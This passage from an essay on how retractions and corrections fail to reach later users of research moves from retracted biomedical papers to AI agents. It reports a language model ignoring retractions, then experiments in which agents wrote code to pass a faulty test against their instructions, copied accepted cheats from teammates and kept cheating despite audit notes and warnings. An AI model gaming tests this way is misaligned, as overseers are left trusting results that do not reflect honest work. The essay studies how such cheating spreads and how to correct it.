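A correction may not reach everyone who later uses the paper. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted paper after its retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction (*Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, 2021). Some of the researchers who did not mention it had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. But many researchers work from a saved copy or take the reference from another paper, neither of which will show the notice.

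The claim also remains in papers that relied on it, such as the studies that used the cancer microbiome data. Readers may see it there without looking up the source.

Agents have a similar problem, because retracting a paper does not remove what a language model has already learned from it. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or seriously criticized. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or criticism. GPT-4o mini is now old, and current agents can look papers up. A scaffold could also check each reference against a public database of retractions before the agent uses it, at almost no cost.

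That check finds only formal retractions, so it will miss an artifact that nobody has noticed in an agent's paper. A shared memory can then spread the error quickly. In Research City, a library keeps the papers from every funded project, and agents cite them in their next proposals. If one of those papers turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find every proposal, note and result that depended on it. Links from each claim to its evidence, like those in the log that Yin and colleagues propose, would make this possible.

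### Agents that copied a cheat

Experiments on a different fault suggest that a correction may not be enough even when agents see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

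Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

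Vaid tried several ways of discouraging the copying. They come from separate experiments, so each row should be compared only with itself.

| Correction | Cheated without it (%) | Cheated with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96 | 68 |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95 | 81 |
| The same note, with the older GPT-4.1 | 86 | 44 |
| An honest agent's note, in the record above its own code | 96 | 93 |
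| An honest agent's warning in the team chat | 64 | 21 |

The line about the audit is the closest thing to a retraction notice, but two thirds of the agents copied the cheat despite it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning in the chat worked much better than a note in the record. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

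Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. After three further rounds, 30 percent of the agents were cheating, or 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated, so restarting an agent removed most of the effect.

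Copying a cheat differs from believing an artifact because the agent doesn't have to believe anything false. Vaid's agents had instructions that forbade the cheat, but copying it got them past a test that honest code could not pass. Many cited the earlier acceptance as permission, and they could also learn from the record how to do it. An agent that builds on an artifact breaks no rule and may sincerely believe the claim.

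Artifacts could be easier or harder to correct than cheats. An agent whose only goal is the right answer has no reason to keep using a claim after learning that it is false. But Vaid's agents could recognize a cheat from their instructions, whereas nothing in an agent's instructions identifies an artifact. The experiments did not measure belief, so they cannot show which effect is stronger. To find out, researchers could run a similar experiment in which they put a false finding into a shared record, mark it as retracted for only some agents, and count how many in each group use it in their next study.
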